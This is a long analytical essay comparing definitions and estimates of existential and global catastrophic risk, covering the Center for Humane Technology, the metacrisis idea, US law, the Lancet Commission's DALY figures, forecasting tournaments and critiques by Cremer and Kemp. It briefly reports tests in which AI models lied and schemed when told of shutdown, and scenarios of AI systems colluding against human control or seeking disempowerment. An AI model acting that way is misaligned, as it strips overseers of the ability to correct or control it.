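The center's current issues page, *AI in Society*, divides the effects of AI into five domains. It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". The center does not separate threats to survival from threats to the quality of life, but most of its examples fit one category or the other.

| Domain | Threats to survival | Threats to the quality of life |
|---|---|---|
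| Relationships, community and values | None | Chatbots flatter people, make them dependent and displace their friends |
| Work, dignity and meaning | Only indirect, through unrest and unstable institutions | People lose their jobs and sense of purpose, or work at a pace that an AI system sets |
| Centralised power and decentralised tools | Individuals or small groups use AI to make biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks | A few companies gain more influence than entire nations, and surveillance spreads |
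| Breakdown of shared understanding | Only indirect, through a weaker ability to act together | People distrust one another and no longer know what is true |
| Loss of control | Critical infrastructure fails, or AI systems work together against human control | People cannot challenge or correct the decisions that machines make about them |

Only two of the five domains contain a direct threat to survival. If engineers could make AI systems perfectly obedient and keep them away from terrorists, most of the problems in the right-hand column would remain, because a company can use an obedient system to replace its workers or keep lonely people talking to it. The center's newest area of work, announced for 2026 and titled "AI and What Makes Us Human", also belongs mainly in that column. In it, the center asks what norms, legal protections and rights people will need to keep their lives meaningful.

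### Chaos and dystopia

In his April TED talk, *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) describes two bad outcomes that depend on who holds the power of AI.

One approach is to spread AI as widely as possible, with open models and little regulation. Every business, laboratory and 16-year-old could then use the latest systems, but so could criminals and terrorists. Harris thinks the result would probably be chaos, with floods of faked content, more fraud, attacks on infrastructure and dangerous new uses of biology. The opposite approach is to let only a few trusted companies or governments control AI. Harris thinks this would probably lead to dystopia, because those few would have unprecedented wealth and power, and an authoritarian state could watch everyone.

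Each approach is a natural reaction to the dangers of the other. A government that fears homemade pathogens will want to restrict AI tightly, and citizens who fear that government will want AI to be available to everyone. Harris recommends a "narrow path" between them, on which anyone who gains power from AI bears a matching responsibility. The first steps would include making AI companies legally liable for defective products and protecting employees who report dangers. These measures are modest compared with the two endings, and Harris concedes that AI is a harder problem than nuclear testing or the ozone layer, on which governments did cooperate.

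Harris's two endings resemble two of Ord's three outcomes, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, but Harris does not claim that either would be permanent. The two could also happen together. The center's issues page puts centralised power and decentralised tools in the same domain because the center expects both at once, so a country could have a government that watches everyone and still suffer constant cyberattacks. Both endings also assume that somebody controls the AI. Harris doubts this, citing tests in which AI models lied and schemed when told that they would be shut down.

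### The "anti-human future"

In 2026 Harris warned increasingly about work and political power. *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026) reported one such warning in February. A month later, on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Harris listed misuse, economic harm, concentrated power and surveillance among the dangers to avoid. By then Harris was calling the likely result of the AI race an "anti-human future".

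Tristan Harris explained the phrase most fully in April, in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026), an episode of Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense. His argument comes from "The Intelligence Curse", an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. When a country grows rich from oil or diamonds, its government can be left with little reason to educate its people, keep them healthy or listen to them, because its money comes from the resource. Economists call this the "resource curse". Tristan Harris expects AI to have the same effect if it comes to produce, say, half or 70 per cent of economic growth. Companies would no longer need people's labour and governments would no longer need their taxes, so ordinary people would lose the bargaining power that both had given them.

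Harris expects new cancer drugs and antibiotics alongside mass disempowerment, so this future would degrade human life without threatening survival. He also regards human downgrading as an earlier version of the same curse, in which technology companies grew rich by making people more distracted and lonely.

However, the comparison with oil does not justify Harris's confidence that this future is coming. Norway put its oil money into a public fund and remained a democracy, as Harris acknowledges when he calls for an "intelligence dividend" modelled on that fund. Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, so the outcome may depend on how well a country is governed when the new wealth arrives.

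Harris adds that AI's harms can destroy its benefits, which cannot protect us in return. A cancer drug would not stop an engineered pathogen, and would be useless if the pathogen killed everyone. The Center for Humane Technology made the same point in its 2023 podcast introduction to "The AI Dilemma", writing that if the dystopia is bad enough, it won't matter how good the utopia is. The argument is convincing for a pathogen that kills everyone but weaker for unemployment, because a richer society can pay people who lose their jobs. The intelligence dividend would be a benefit of AI that repaired one of its harms.

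### Schmachtenberger's metacrisis

Raskin warned in "The AI Dilemma" that people who tackled addiction or misinformation separately would never reach the "generator functions" behind them. The social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger uses the same term in a broader theory, the metacrisis. His organisation, The Consilience Project, defines the metacrisis in *About the Project* as the interconnected problems that make civilisation fragile, together with "the common underlying dynamics that give rise to them". *Metacrisis*, an overview of the idea, gives ecological destruction, nuclear war and threats from AI as examples of the problems, and names perverse economic incentives and multipolar traps as generator functions.

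In a multipolar trap, each party acts sensibly but all end up worse off. Suppose two AI companies would both like to spend six months testing their products. If only one does, it will lose its customers to the other. Both therefore release early, and the public gets two untested products. Schmachtenberger thinks preventing one catastrophe at a time will not be enough, because the same dynamics will keep producing new ones.

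Schmachtenberger's documented links to the center are personal and intellectual. The center introduced Schmachtenberger as a friend and mentor of Harris in the June 2021 podcast episode *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger*. The two also recorded a follow-up conversation, according to Civilization Emerging's *YUA Podcast Club*. Harris's two endings closely resemble those in *The Metacrisis with Daniel Schmachtenberger*, which describes societies as tending towards either catastrophes or dystopias, with a "third attractor" as the way out. But the center's issues page does not use the word "metacrisis", and Harris does not name Schmachtenberger in the published text of his TED talk, so it would be wrong to treat the theory as the center's official position.

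The theory depends on the causes being shared. Wilberg (2025), in *Metacrisis and AI governance*, a slide deck sympathetic to Schmachtenberger, finds three separate dynamics: perverse incentives, races, and selection for the most ruthless competitors. Some problems combine all three, but no single dynamic explains every case. Wilberg also notes that AI governance researchers already knew about races and about threats that worsen one another. Wilberg considers the idea that civilisation itself pursues the wrong goals more distinctive, and it would call for far more radical change than a treaty or a safety standard.

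### Weakened institutions

The best argument for the center's approach is that degradation has already begun and may disable the institutions people need to deal with every other threat. Researchers can study polarisation or loneliness without forecasting superintelligence, and a society that cannot agree on basic facts will struggle to respond to a pandemic, a nuclear crisis or a dangerous AI system.

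Even a small decline could matter a great deal. Suppose 100 events would each become a global catastrophe if nobody intervened, and healthy institutions stop 95 of them. If distrust lowers that number to 90, the number of catastrophes doubles from five to ten. The same five additional failures would be a larger proportional increase for a society that had been better at preventing disasters.

There is less agreement about how far social media has caused such a decline. *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?* (Grimes, 2020) put the question to an online forum for effective altruists. One reply cites studies suggesting that fake news and "echo chambers" are smaller problems than many people assume, and a book by Hugo Mercier arguing that people are less gullible than their critics think. Harris asked Wiblin to look at the broad direction over many years, because companies keep changing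 their algorithms and a study of one month soon goes out of date. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test.

### Reversible harms and the word "existential"

Critics mainly object that the center describes serious but reversible harms in the language of extinction. Grimes thought Harris's claim might fit the second half of Bostrom's definition, the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Another forum member called many of the effects "terrible" but did not think they threatened existential catastrophe, except perhaps if surveillance led to an inescapable dystopia.

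The center's own statements support this criticism. In the same document that calls human downgrading an existential threat, it says that better design can reverse the damage, and that "only about 1,000 people need to change what they're doing". In *The AI Doc Opens Friday*, a post about a 2026 documentary, it again tells readers that they can still choose a different future. Harris told Wiblin that YouTube had reduced some of its worst effects over the previous two years. Harm that a company can undo within two years is not permanent in Bostrom's sense. There is also a practical cost to the wider use of the word, because a government that hears both a nuclear winter and a distracting app described as existential learns nothing about which is more urgent. (Critics of existential risk research often have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.)

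Harris has responded to the charge of exaggeration by saying that hardly anyone listened for ten years, so critics of social media had to shout. In the TED talk, Harris tells anyone tempted to dismiss the argument as "doom-speak" to beware of wishful thinking. These replies may explain the center's tone, but they do not show that "existential" is the right word.

A better reply is that human downgrading raises existential risk without being an existential catastrophe itself. Another forum member argued that recommendation algorithms are risk factors in Ord's sense, because they can keep billions of people absorbed in political scandals during a deadly pandemic. *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs* similarly calls them an "existential risk amplifier". On this view, downgrading need not be permanent to matter, since a decade of distrust would be enough if a pandemic arrived during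 it.

A more ambitious reply is that harms reversible in principle can become very hard to reverse in practice. Researchers on accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment study how small losses could build up this way. The center's account suggests one mechanism, since companies are eroding the attention, trust and some of the agreement about facts that a society needs to regulate them. The intelligence curse suggests another. Workers have often won rights by threatening to strike, and people whose labour nobody needs could not make that threat.

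## Definitions by numbers: deaths, lost years of health and probabilities

Some governments, health researchers and forecasters avoid disputes over words such as "existential" and "potential" by choosing something they can count, such as deaths, lost years of healthy life or survivors. They can then ask how likely that number is to cross a given threshold.

People who care mostly about the far future and people who care mostly about those alive today can agree on whether a famine killed 800 million people, even if they never agree on how much of humanity's potential it destroyed. Numbers also make forecasts comparable. If one forecaster gives "catastrophe" a 5 per cent chance this century and another gives it 20 per cent, they may disagree about what will happen or only about what the word means. A numerical threshold rules out the second possibility. Governments need numbers for planning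 too. An official can work out how much grain a country must store to get through two failed harvests, but not how to prepare for a loss described only as "most of humanity's potential".

Numerical definitions still depend on a choice of what to count, which is partly a value judgement. If harm is measured only in deaths, a permanent worldwide dictatorship that kills nobody counts as harmless.

### Extinction in American law

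The simplest numerical threshold for existential risk is zero survivors. The US Congress adopted this standard in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which it passed in December 2022 as part of a large defence bill. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to do significant harm to human civilisation, or to set it back, on a global scale.

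An unrecoverable collapse is therefore not an existential catastrophe in American law. If a war left ten thousand survivors whose descendants never rebuilt civilisation, Bostrom and Ord would call it existential, but an official applying the Act would have to call it a global catastrophe. A permanent dictatorship would not be existential under the Act either, and it would be a global catastrophe only if the official counted a loss of freedom as harm to civilisation. This wider category has no death toll or other threshold, so two officials could read the same figures on Covid-19 and disagree about whether the pandemic had set civilisation back.

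The narrow definition of existential risk makes little practical difference, because the Act also creates duties concerning global catastrophic risk. An emergency agency could do nothing after an extinction, so its plans for food, water and shelter have to concern disasters with survivors. The Act required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk from a set of threats and hazards. RAND (2024), a research organisation, wrote the assessment through a centre it runs for the department. It covers six threats and hazards:

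- the use and development of AI
- asteroid and comet impacts
- sudden and severe changes to the climate
- nuclear war
- severe pandemics, whether natural or the result of synthetic biology
- supervolcanoes

RAND concluded that the overall risk had risen in recent years and would probably rise further over the next decade. Its list adds two natural hazards to the Future of Life Institute's four threats. All six are causes, so the list does not specify how severe the outcome must be to count. The words "sudden and severe" also largely exclude the slow collapses that Liu and colleagues describe.

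### From hundreds of threats to 17

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health published a much longer list in October 2026. The Commission, which the medical journal *The Lancet* announced in 2022, has 35 members. Its co-chairs are Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington.

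The Lancet Commission defines a threat as one of the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that Kanem called this definition "deliberately inclusive" and said it was why obesity and poor education were on the same list as nuclear war.

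The Commission began with hundreds of diseases, injuries, social conditions and other dangers. According to Arab48's *من السمنة إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), it chose among them by how much harm to health each was expected to cause, whether data were available to model it, and whether governments could take practical steps against it. Ibrahim Abubakar, an epidemiologist on the Commission, explained the last criterion to The Guardian, as reported in UNN's *AI and nuclear conflict named as threats to human extinction by 2100*. He said the Commission wanted to show policymakers how much change they could realistically achieve, not to scare them.

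The Commission then arranged the threats in a pyramid with four categories. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100* quotes these categories from the report. The top category contains threats that could lead to human extinction by 2100. The other three, in descending order, are major catastrophic threats, major risks and causes, and the wider threat landscape. The 17 threats are those in the top two categories.

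Only two of the 17 threats have extinction potential: nuclear conflict, with the famine that would follow it, and the malicious use of AI, including to develop biological weapons. The other 15, classed as major catastrophic threats, are air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, climate change, the collapse of international aid for health, conventional war, high alcohol use, high blood pressure, income inequality, low educational attainment, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing. Thirteen of the 17 have no counterpart among RAND's six.

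Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely to cause a disaster of this kind before 2100. The Commission also left out mirror life because it judged that it was too early to put a number on the danger. Nobody has yet made mirror bacteria, which would consist of molecules that are mirror images of those in natural organisms, but some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them.

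### Avoidable years of health

The Commission compares threats using the DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Dying at 50 instead of 80 counts as 30 DALYs. Living for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health counts as 2 DALYs (10 × 0.2).

For each threat, the Commission modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst future between 2025 and 2100, and took the difference:

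Avoidable DALYs = DALYs in the worst scenario − DALYs in the best scenario

The worst climate change scenario, with 4.4°C of warming, leads to 1.89 billion more DALYs than the best, with about 1.8°C, mostly from causes such as extreme heat and polluted air. The true figure is probably higher, according to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026), because the estimate excludes displacement, drought and effects on mental health.

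The table below gives the figures Europa Press reports for six of the threats. The last column is calculated by treating one billion DALYs as equal to two Covid-19 pandemics, as the Commission does.

| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025 to 2100 | Equivalent in Covid-19 pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion | 46 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion | 32 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion | 28 |
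| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion | 21 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion | 19 |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | 4 |

These figures can help a government choose where to act. UNN reports that obesity and poor mental health were among the main threats in rich regions, while in poor regions low educational attainment was one of the largest causes of lost health. But the rows cannot be added together. If a man with obesity and high blood pressure dies of a heart attack that treatment for either condition would have prevented, the lost years count towards both threats. Dockrill reports that the Commission forecast 246 billion DALYs from all disease and injury over the period. The difference due to obesity alone equals about 9 per cent of that total.

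News reports differ on how to apply the threshold of one billion DALYs that a major catastrophic threat has to pass. Dockrill applies it to avoidable DALYs. Anderson quotes Kanem as applying it to the DALYs forecast in the "reference scenario", the future the Commission expects if current trends continue, and the World Health Summit's text also refers to what each threat will cause. The two readings can give different lists. For example, a disease that would cause three billion DALYs, of which policy could prevent only 400 million, would pass under Kanem's wording but not Dockrill's. UNN applies the threshold to the threats "collectively", which must be a mistake, since obesity alone exceeds it 23 times over.

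### The two threats with "extinction potential"

The Commission estimates that preventing nuclear conflict could avoid about 133 million deaths and 9.35 billion DALYs by 2100. The first figure is an expected value, which accounts for how unlikely a nuclear war is, so it is much lower than the five billion deaths from such a war in the model by Xia and colleagues. If a war would kill five billion people, lowering its probability by about 2.7 percentage points would save 133 million lives on average (0.0266 × 5 billion). The figure is therefore not an estimate of a nuclear war's death toll, and it does not imply that such a war would kill too few people to count as a global catastrophe.

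The two nuclear figures work out to about 70 DALYs per death. That is more years than most people have left to live, so part of the total probably comes from illness and injury among survivors.

The nuclear estimate has at least some history behind it. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the Commission's count of 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, or about one close call every three years. None led to a nuclear war, so the count shows how often near misses happen but not how likely one is to become a war, or how likely a war is to leave no survivors.

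CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* notes that the estimate of 10.4 billion DALYs for malicious AI is theoretical, because no malicious AI event has yet occurred on a global scale. The label is misleading, because the category includes a scenario that could occur without anyone acting with malice. Besides biological weapons and cyberattacks on hospitals and banks, the Commission includes loss of control over an AI system that comes to seek "human disempowerment or elimination" as a step towards some other goal. That scenario is closer to what the Future of Life Institute means by existential risk from AI than to terrorism.

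### How AI can score close to obesity

The figure for malicious AI, 10.4 billion, is less than half the 23.1 billion for obesity. CNN describes the AI figure as about the same as those for obesity and natural pandemics, which is wrong for obesity. A threat to everyone's life surprisingly scores lower than a common health condition, and a rough calculation shows how this can happen.

Suppose that an AI system or an engineered pathogen kills all ten billion people alive at the time, and that each loses an average of 40 years of healthy life. The total loss is 10 billion × 40 = 400 billion DALYs. If the chance of this happening by 2100 is 3 per cent and good policy could eliminate it, that policy would save an expected 0.03 × 400 billion = 12 billion DALYs. Obesity causes a much smaller loss per person, but the loss is certain and already affects a large part of the world. Its 23.1 billion DALYs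 average 2.3 years for each of the same ten billion people, compared with an expected loss of 1.2 years from a 3 per cent chance of losing 40.

The result depends heavily on the probability. With a chance of 0.4 per cent, the expected saving falls to 1.6 billion DALYs, less than the figure for climate change. Anderson reports that these two probabilities are the estimates AI specialists and a group of skilled general forecasters gave for extinction from AI by 2100, and that the Commission used both. The score for AI could therefore move most of the way down the table without any new evidence about AI, if the Commission gave more weight to one group than to the other. The score for obesity could not change in this way, because doctors have measured obesity in millions of patients.

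The calculation also has a maximum score of 400 billion DALYs, for certain extinction, which is only about 17 times the score for obesity. Bostrom assumes that the Earth could support another 10¹⁸ years of human life, which would make the loss 2.5 million times larger than that maximum.

### What the measure leaves out

Most of that gap arises because the Commission stops counting at 2100, which leaves out the later generations that an extinction would prevent. The cut-off also affects slower threats. Europa Press reports that without deep cuts in emissions, losses from climate change will keep accumulating after 2100, which helps explain why climate change scores so low. Someone who gives little weight to the distant future might accept the cut-off, and forecasts for 2150 would be even less reliable than forecasts for 2090. But although the Commission chose the date for modelling reasons,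 it has the same effect as a moral view about which people matter.

DALY totals also don't include a loss for people who are never born, whereas a smaller future population is a loss on Bostrom's assumptions about value. Dockrill reports that better education would lower the total burden partly by slowing population growth, since fewer people means fewer illnesses. In the extreme case, extinction would add many DALYs on the day it happened and none afterwards, because nobody would be left to fall ill.

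The tests for inclusion exclude other dangers. Mirror life is not on the list because it is too poorly understood, but that is no evidence that it is safe. A threat that nobody could do anything about would score zero however deadly it was, because its best and worst scenarios would be the same. This scoring makes sense in a guide for health ministers, who need to know what they can change, but it would be a poor measure of how much danger humanity is in.

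A loss of freedom also isn't counted unless it damages someone's health. Suppose a permanent worldwide dictatorship gives everyone good food and medical care, and bans tobacco and alcohol. It would count as an improvement, since smoking and high alcohol use are both on the list. The Commission mentions human disempowerment as a danger from AI, but disempowerment would add nothing to the 10.4 billion if people stayed healthy.

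The best defence of the Commission is that it does not rely on DALYs alone, which would rank nuclear conflict below income inequality. The Commission puts the two threats with extinction potential at the top of the pyramid whatever their scores, in effect judging that extinction is bad in a way DALYs do not capture. According to an editorial in *The Lancet* quoted by CNN, the aim is to prompt action and not to rank threats. But the World Health Summit subtitled the launch "A New Framework for Prioritizing Action", and it is hard to set priorities without ranking anything.

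### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The probabilities of 0.4 and 3 per cent come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts, most of them on a particular threat such as AI, nuclear war or disease. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-founder of the institute, popularised the term "superforecaster" through research funded by US intelligence.

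The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that killed at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. The five-year limit excludes slow disasters, so a famine that killed 15 per cent of people over 12 years might not qualify. The definition of extinction is slightly broader than the ordinary meaning, because forecasters would have had to count it as extinction even if 4,000 people survived and their descendants repopulated the Earth.

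Participants first made forecasts alone and then worked in teams, where they exchanged written arguments and tried to persuade one another. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay participants for accurate forecasts, they based rewards for the distant questions partly on how well participants predicted what others would say. They could score shorter-term questions against actual events.

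These were the median answers at the end, meaning that half of each group gave a higher figure and half a lower one.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |

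The tournament's separate questions about catastrophe and extinction produced different rankings of AI and nuclear weapons, a difference that a single question about "existential risk" would have hidden. The superforecasters thought a catastrophe from nuclear weapons twice as likely as one from AI, but extinction from AI more than five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough guide, but it suggests that about one in five AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with fewer than one in fifty nuclear catastrophes. Which threat is worse therefore depends on how much it matters that some people survive.

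Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates. One explanation is that people who already think a threat is serious are more likely to become experts on it, which would raise the experts' estimates. Another is that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next few months or years, where predicting little change is usually right, and that this habit makes their forecasts less accurate when a technology has no precedent.

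Some of the shorter-term forecasts have since come due. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had come due, and people who had done well on those questions did not give consistently higher or lower probabilities of extinction. The results are a reason to distrust both groups' forecasts about the pace of AI, but they do not show which group's estimate of the risk of extinction is better.

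Waiting until 2100 would hardly show which group was better at estimating the risk. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.6 per cent chance of surviving AI until then, and the experts gave it 97 per cent. If humanity does survive, the result would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.996 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. A numerical definition makes it clear what would count as being right, but judging who is good at estimating small probabilities usually takes many repeated cases, which a definition cannot supply.

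The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its figures were four years old when the Lancet Commission used them in 2026, and developments in AI had already outpaced forecasters' predictions within three years.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has asked AI researchers about similar dangers, though less exactly. Harris began "The AI Dilemma" with a claim based on its 2022 survey, that half of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction through loss of control. AI Impacts contacted about 4,300 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and 738 responded. It put this question to only part of the sample, and 162 people answered it, which is under a quarter of those who took part and about 4 per cent of those contacted.

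The question covered the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. A researcher who thought there was a 9 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment and a 1 per cent chance of extinction would answer 10 per cent, and so would one who believed the reverse. The question therefore measures something close to existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, and nobody can recover a figure for extinction alone from the answers. Harris's version of the question left out disempowerment and mentioned only extinction.

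A small change in the question had a large effect. Another group of respondents estimated the probability of the same outcome from future advances in AI generally, with no mention of control, and their median answer was 5 per cent. The two medians cannot both be accurate, because catastrophes from AI include those from uncontrollable AI and so must be at least as likely. Mentioning control may have brought a particular story to mind and made the outcome seem more likely. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since different people answered the two questions.

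AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The median was again 10 per cent when the question mentioned inability to control AI and 5 per cent when it did not. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. With the larger sample, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, people who care about the subject may still have been more likely to reply, and the answers are now three years old.

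### Comparing the estimates

Ord published the best-known set of individual estimates in 2020. They cover existential catastrophe over the following hundred years, including unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, while the tournament's figures cover only extinction by 2100.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe | Experts: extinction | Superforecasters: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
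| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Ord's wider definition and longer period should both make his probabilities higher. For AI, the definition may explain much of the gap, because Ord counts a machine-run world in which people survive without power and the forecasters do not. The experts' figure for nuclear war is more than five times Ord's even though their definition is narrower, so the difference there reflects disagreement about the danger itself.

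Definitions matter even more for estimates in the news, because public figures seldom say exactly what they are estimating. Anderson lists several alongside the Commission's. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent that AI will kill all humans within a decade. This is over three times the probability that the tournament's AI experts gave to nearly the same event over the rest of the century, so the two estimates really do conflict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance in 2025 that things would go "really, really badly" with AI. His figure is higher than Hubinger's but may refer to a milder event, perhaps one that humanity would survive and recover from.

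## Objections to existential risk as a category

The researchers whose definitions appear above all find existential risk a useful category and disagree mainly about what it includes. Other writers object to the category itself, though none of those discussed here considers extinction unimportant. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think the leading definitions depend on a vision of the ideal future that few people share. Several ethicists and AI researchers think that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom technology is already harming.

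### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp (2021), researchers at the Oxford institute and the Cambridge centre, objected to the definitions from inside the field. *Democratising Risk* calls the study of global catastrophes vital but criticises what it names the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing).

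The beliefs reinforce one another. If future beings could be much happier than we are, a total utilitarian will want as many of them as possible. Bostrom has estimated that our region of the universe could support 10³⁸ simulated minds per century. Compared with a population that large, almost nothing that happens to eight billion people carries much weight, and failing to reach such a future looks like a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp offer this as a simplified model and do not claim that every writer in the field accepts all of it.

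Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can measure lost value without a view about which futures are valuable. Bostrom supplies one by making technological maturity the goal. In his scheme, a nuclear war that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe, and so is a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find that pairing strange. (Bostrom need not think the two equally bad, but he does have to regard both as drastic losses.)

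Ord tries to avoid the problem by leaving "potential" open. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what it should aim for. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot tell whether their potential is safe before they know what it is. They think Ord has in practice already partly decided what it is, because he counts a permanent return to foraging as an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares more about freedom or equality than about technology might not. They see an advantage in Bostrom's definition, because readers who reject its values can at least see what they are rejecting.

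Postponing the question is also difficult because protective measures can destroy things people value. Bostrom has described a world in which new inventions make mass destruction so easy that only constant surveillance could prevent it. Everyone might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored by officials who could send police or drones. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's paper lists worldwide surveillance among its policy implications, although some readers treat the scenario as a thought experiment. People who mainly fear homemade weapons might accept the tags, while those who mainly fear permanent tyranny would see them as a step towards an existential catastrophe.

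Cremer and Kemp therefore ask who should make such choices. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and total utilitarians are only some of those. Their evidence on transhumanism is thinner. They cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association that drew 760 responses, 90 per cent from men, but it didn't measure how many other people would accept transhumanist ideas. Cremer and Kemp say that nobody knows. They also grant that an unpopular view may be correct. They worry that a small group, based mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and funded largely by very rich donors, could risk everyone's future on it.

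Cremer and Kemp argue that fear of extinction would be an excellent excuse for emergency powers. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had more deaths, even after allowing for the size of the disaster.

Their main proposal is to divide the field into four subjects.

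| Subject | What researchers would study |
|---|---|
| Extinction ethics | Whether human extinction would be bad, and why |
| Existential ethics | Which forms of society are better than others, now and in the far future |
| Catastrophic risks | What causes global catastrophes and how likely they are |
| Extinction risks | What makes human extinction more likely |

Scientists could then work on the last two subjects without first settling the ethics. The division might also prevent a mistake the press often makes, which is to report Ord's one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction. Cremer and Kemp want surveys, citizens' assemblies and a more varied group of researchers to guide decisions about which risks to take. They think citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and cite polls showing little support for using nuclear weapons.

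### Definitions without the three beliefs

One can define existential catastrophe by lost value without accepting any of the three beliefs. Greaves's proposed formula compares the value of different futures but does not specify what makes a future valuable. Greaves also points to philosophers who think premature extinction might be enormously bad for reasons unrelated to adding up wellbeing.

Suppose that a transhumanist and someone who cares most about freedom and equality both apply Greaves's formula. In this invented example, each gives the expected future a value of 100 and extinction a value of 0, and each requires a loss of more than 50.

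| Event | Loss, according to the transhumanist | Loss, according to the other person |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100 | 100 |
| Permanent worldwide tyranny | 90 | 98 |
| Permanent return to foraging | 99 | 40 |
| Comfortable life with today's technology, for good | 95 | 10 |

They agree that extinction and tyranny would be existential catastrophes but disagree about the other two events. The neutral formula therefore produces a list of catastrophes that depends on the values of whoever applies it. In a summary added when the paper was republished in 2024, Cremer and Kemp write that defining existential risk by loss of value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system". That is too strong, because the second person in the example is not a techno-utopian. But the warning is fair for any list of threats whose compilers have not stated their values.

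Cremer and Kemp accept much of this reply. They think most people would agree that extinction should be avoided, and suggest that listing the dystopias that most moral views reject would be an easier first step than defining potential. A permanent tyranny would surely be on that list. They deny only that this agreement supports longtermism. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a philosopher they cite, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. People who agree that extinction is terrible can therefore disagree about how much worse it is than a catastrophe with survivors.

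The dispute about technology is also partly factual. Ord thinks that if people gave up further technological progress, natural hazards would eventually destroy them. Cremer and Kemp put the best guess for the risk of extinction from natural hazards at between 0 and 0.05 per cent per century. At the top of that range, humanity would last about 200,000 years on average, far short of a billion years. Someone with no interest in becoming posthuman could therefore still regard a permanent halt as a great loss. Cremer and Kemp answer that people could develop defences against asteroids and volcanoes without developing every dangerous technology.

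One of Cremer and Kemp's complaints in 2021 was that researchers rarely asked how to stop dangerous technologies. That complaint is now out of date, because the Future of Life Institute has since campaigned for a pause and then a ban. The institute also demands public support before any ban is lifted, which is close to the democratic control that Cremer and Kemp wanted.

### The distraction objection

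In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 discussion of the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Most of the argument since then has also been about AI, although the same objection could apply to asteroids.

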